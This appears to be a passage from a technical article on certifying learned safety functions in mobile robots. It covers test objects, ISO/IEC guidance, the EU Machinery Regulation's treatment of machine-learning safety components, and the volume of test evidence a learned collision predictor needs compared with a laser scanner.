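The test objects are based on the same assumptions. For laser scanners, they are cylinders and cones that represent bodies and limbs. One covering reflects only 1.8% of the light, about as much as black corduroy trousers. A dark cylinder is a good substitute for a leg if the sensor only measures distance, because its size, position and reflectivity determine whether the scanner detects it. A network that recognises people by their appearance may ignore the cylinder but detect a real leg, or detect the cylinder every time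 but miss a person in a wheelchair or under an umbrella. Testing a learned detector therefore requires many different people, clothes, poses, backgrounds and lighting conditions.

### Rules for learned safety components

Standards for learned safety functions are less developed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects people from an AI-controlled machine, and AI that helps engineers design a safety function. A collision predictor that decides when to stop the robot is an example of the first, and a laser scanner that can stop a learned planner is an example of the second. A technical report only gives guidance, so a manufacturer can't certify a product against it.

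ISO and IEC are preparing a more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, says it covers the same uses and includes specific details on machine learning. Part 3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will give examples of application. It was still a committee draft when its comment period ended on 11 April 2026.

European Union law will change sooner, on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive. Manufacturers will have no transition period in which they can choose between the two, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Some older guides give the original date, 14 January, which was later corrected, according to a table of the changes by the compliance firm IBF Solutions.

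Under the regulation, an outside body must assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" using machine learning. A European Parliament summary lists them among six higher-risk categories that require this assessment. A network that decides when the robot must stop and keeps learning in the customer's building clearly belongs in that category.

The rule is less clear about a network that the manufacturer trains and then freezes before sale. A literal reading excludes it because its behaviour no longer evolves. The rule could also be read more broadly to cover it, because training produced its behaviour and freezing it doesn't make its errors easier to find. *EU Machinery Regulation*, an article by the certification company Nemko, takes the broader view that any AI system performing a safety function needs an outside assessment, but this is one company's interpretation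 and goes further than the Parliament's summary.

The European Commission's guide to the regulation may settle the question, although it won't be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that, as of 11 November 2026, the Commission had published four chapters, including one on the safety of control systems. The editorial group had not yet fully approved the text on AI-supported safety functions. Until it approves that text, a manufacturer that assesses its own frozen network risks a dispute with an authority that interprets the rule more broadly.

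Outside assessment also needs specific criteria, because without them two assessors could reasonably demand different amounts of test data for the same network. *The new European Machinery Regulation*, from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA), says that harmonised standards and national provisions are expected to spell out the requirements for AI and autonomous machines.

### Should a learned predictor carry the safety function?

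A safety function can use a camera without depending on learning. Jacobs describes safety camera systems that monitor reflective strips and detect a person or object when it hides part of a strip. A depth camera can stop a robot when anything comes closer than a set distance. A safety camera's certificate may therefore cover a distance measurement and not a network that recognises people. The buyer has to check which function the certificate covers, at what performance level, and in what light and weather.

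The best argument for a learned safety function is that a laser scanner misses some dangers. A network could detect a person's head and arms above the scanning plane, or recognise that someone beside the path is about to step into it. It could also let the robot work faster. In the earlier example, a robot at 2 m/s had to react 3.88 m from a person walking towards it, but only 1.73 m from a wall. A robot that can't tell people from boxes has to allow the longer distance for both, or drive more slowly.

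That extra speed makes recognition errors dangerous. If the network classifies an approaching person as a box, the robot won't start to react until the person is 1.73 m away, and it will still be moving at 1.5 m/s when they collide. Learned planners may anticipate people better, but this has not been established. In simulated trials by Asselmeier and colleagues, they were no better than classical planners at keeping their distance from pedestrians.

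The main argument against a learned safety function is the amount of evidence it would need. If a person enters the robot's path once an hour and the network is the only protection, a limit of one missed person per million hours means the network can miss at most one person in a million. Showing that it meets this limit takes three million varied test encounters without a miss. No result described so far comes close. Even ORACLE missed 26 in 1,000 simulated collisions, although not every missed prediction leads to an impact. Conformal prediction doesn't avoid the problem, because a stricter guarantee also needs more data.

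After retraining a collision predictor, the manufacturer has to repeat the tests or show why the old results still apply. A change to a scanner's field is quicker to check, because an engineer can measure the new boundary in an afternoon.

The requirement is much easier to meet if the network only adds to a conventional safety function. Suppose the scanner misses one person in 1,000, and the network has to detect 999 in 1,000 of the people it misses. Together they miss one person in a million, but the network needs only about 3,000 successful tests instead of the three million it would need alone. Because the two may share blind spots, all of these tests must involve people the scanner misses, such as someone lying below the scanning plane.

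In this arrangement, the network may slow or stop the robot but can't cancel a stop from the scanner. A collision it misses leaves people no worse off than with the scanner alone, and a false alarm only delays the robot, provided that it's safe to stop there. This holds only as long as nobody relies on the network for anything more. If the designer shortens the protective field or raises the speed limit because the network has worked well so far, people's safety depends on its predictions, and the network needs the same evidence as any other safety function.
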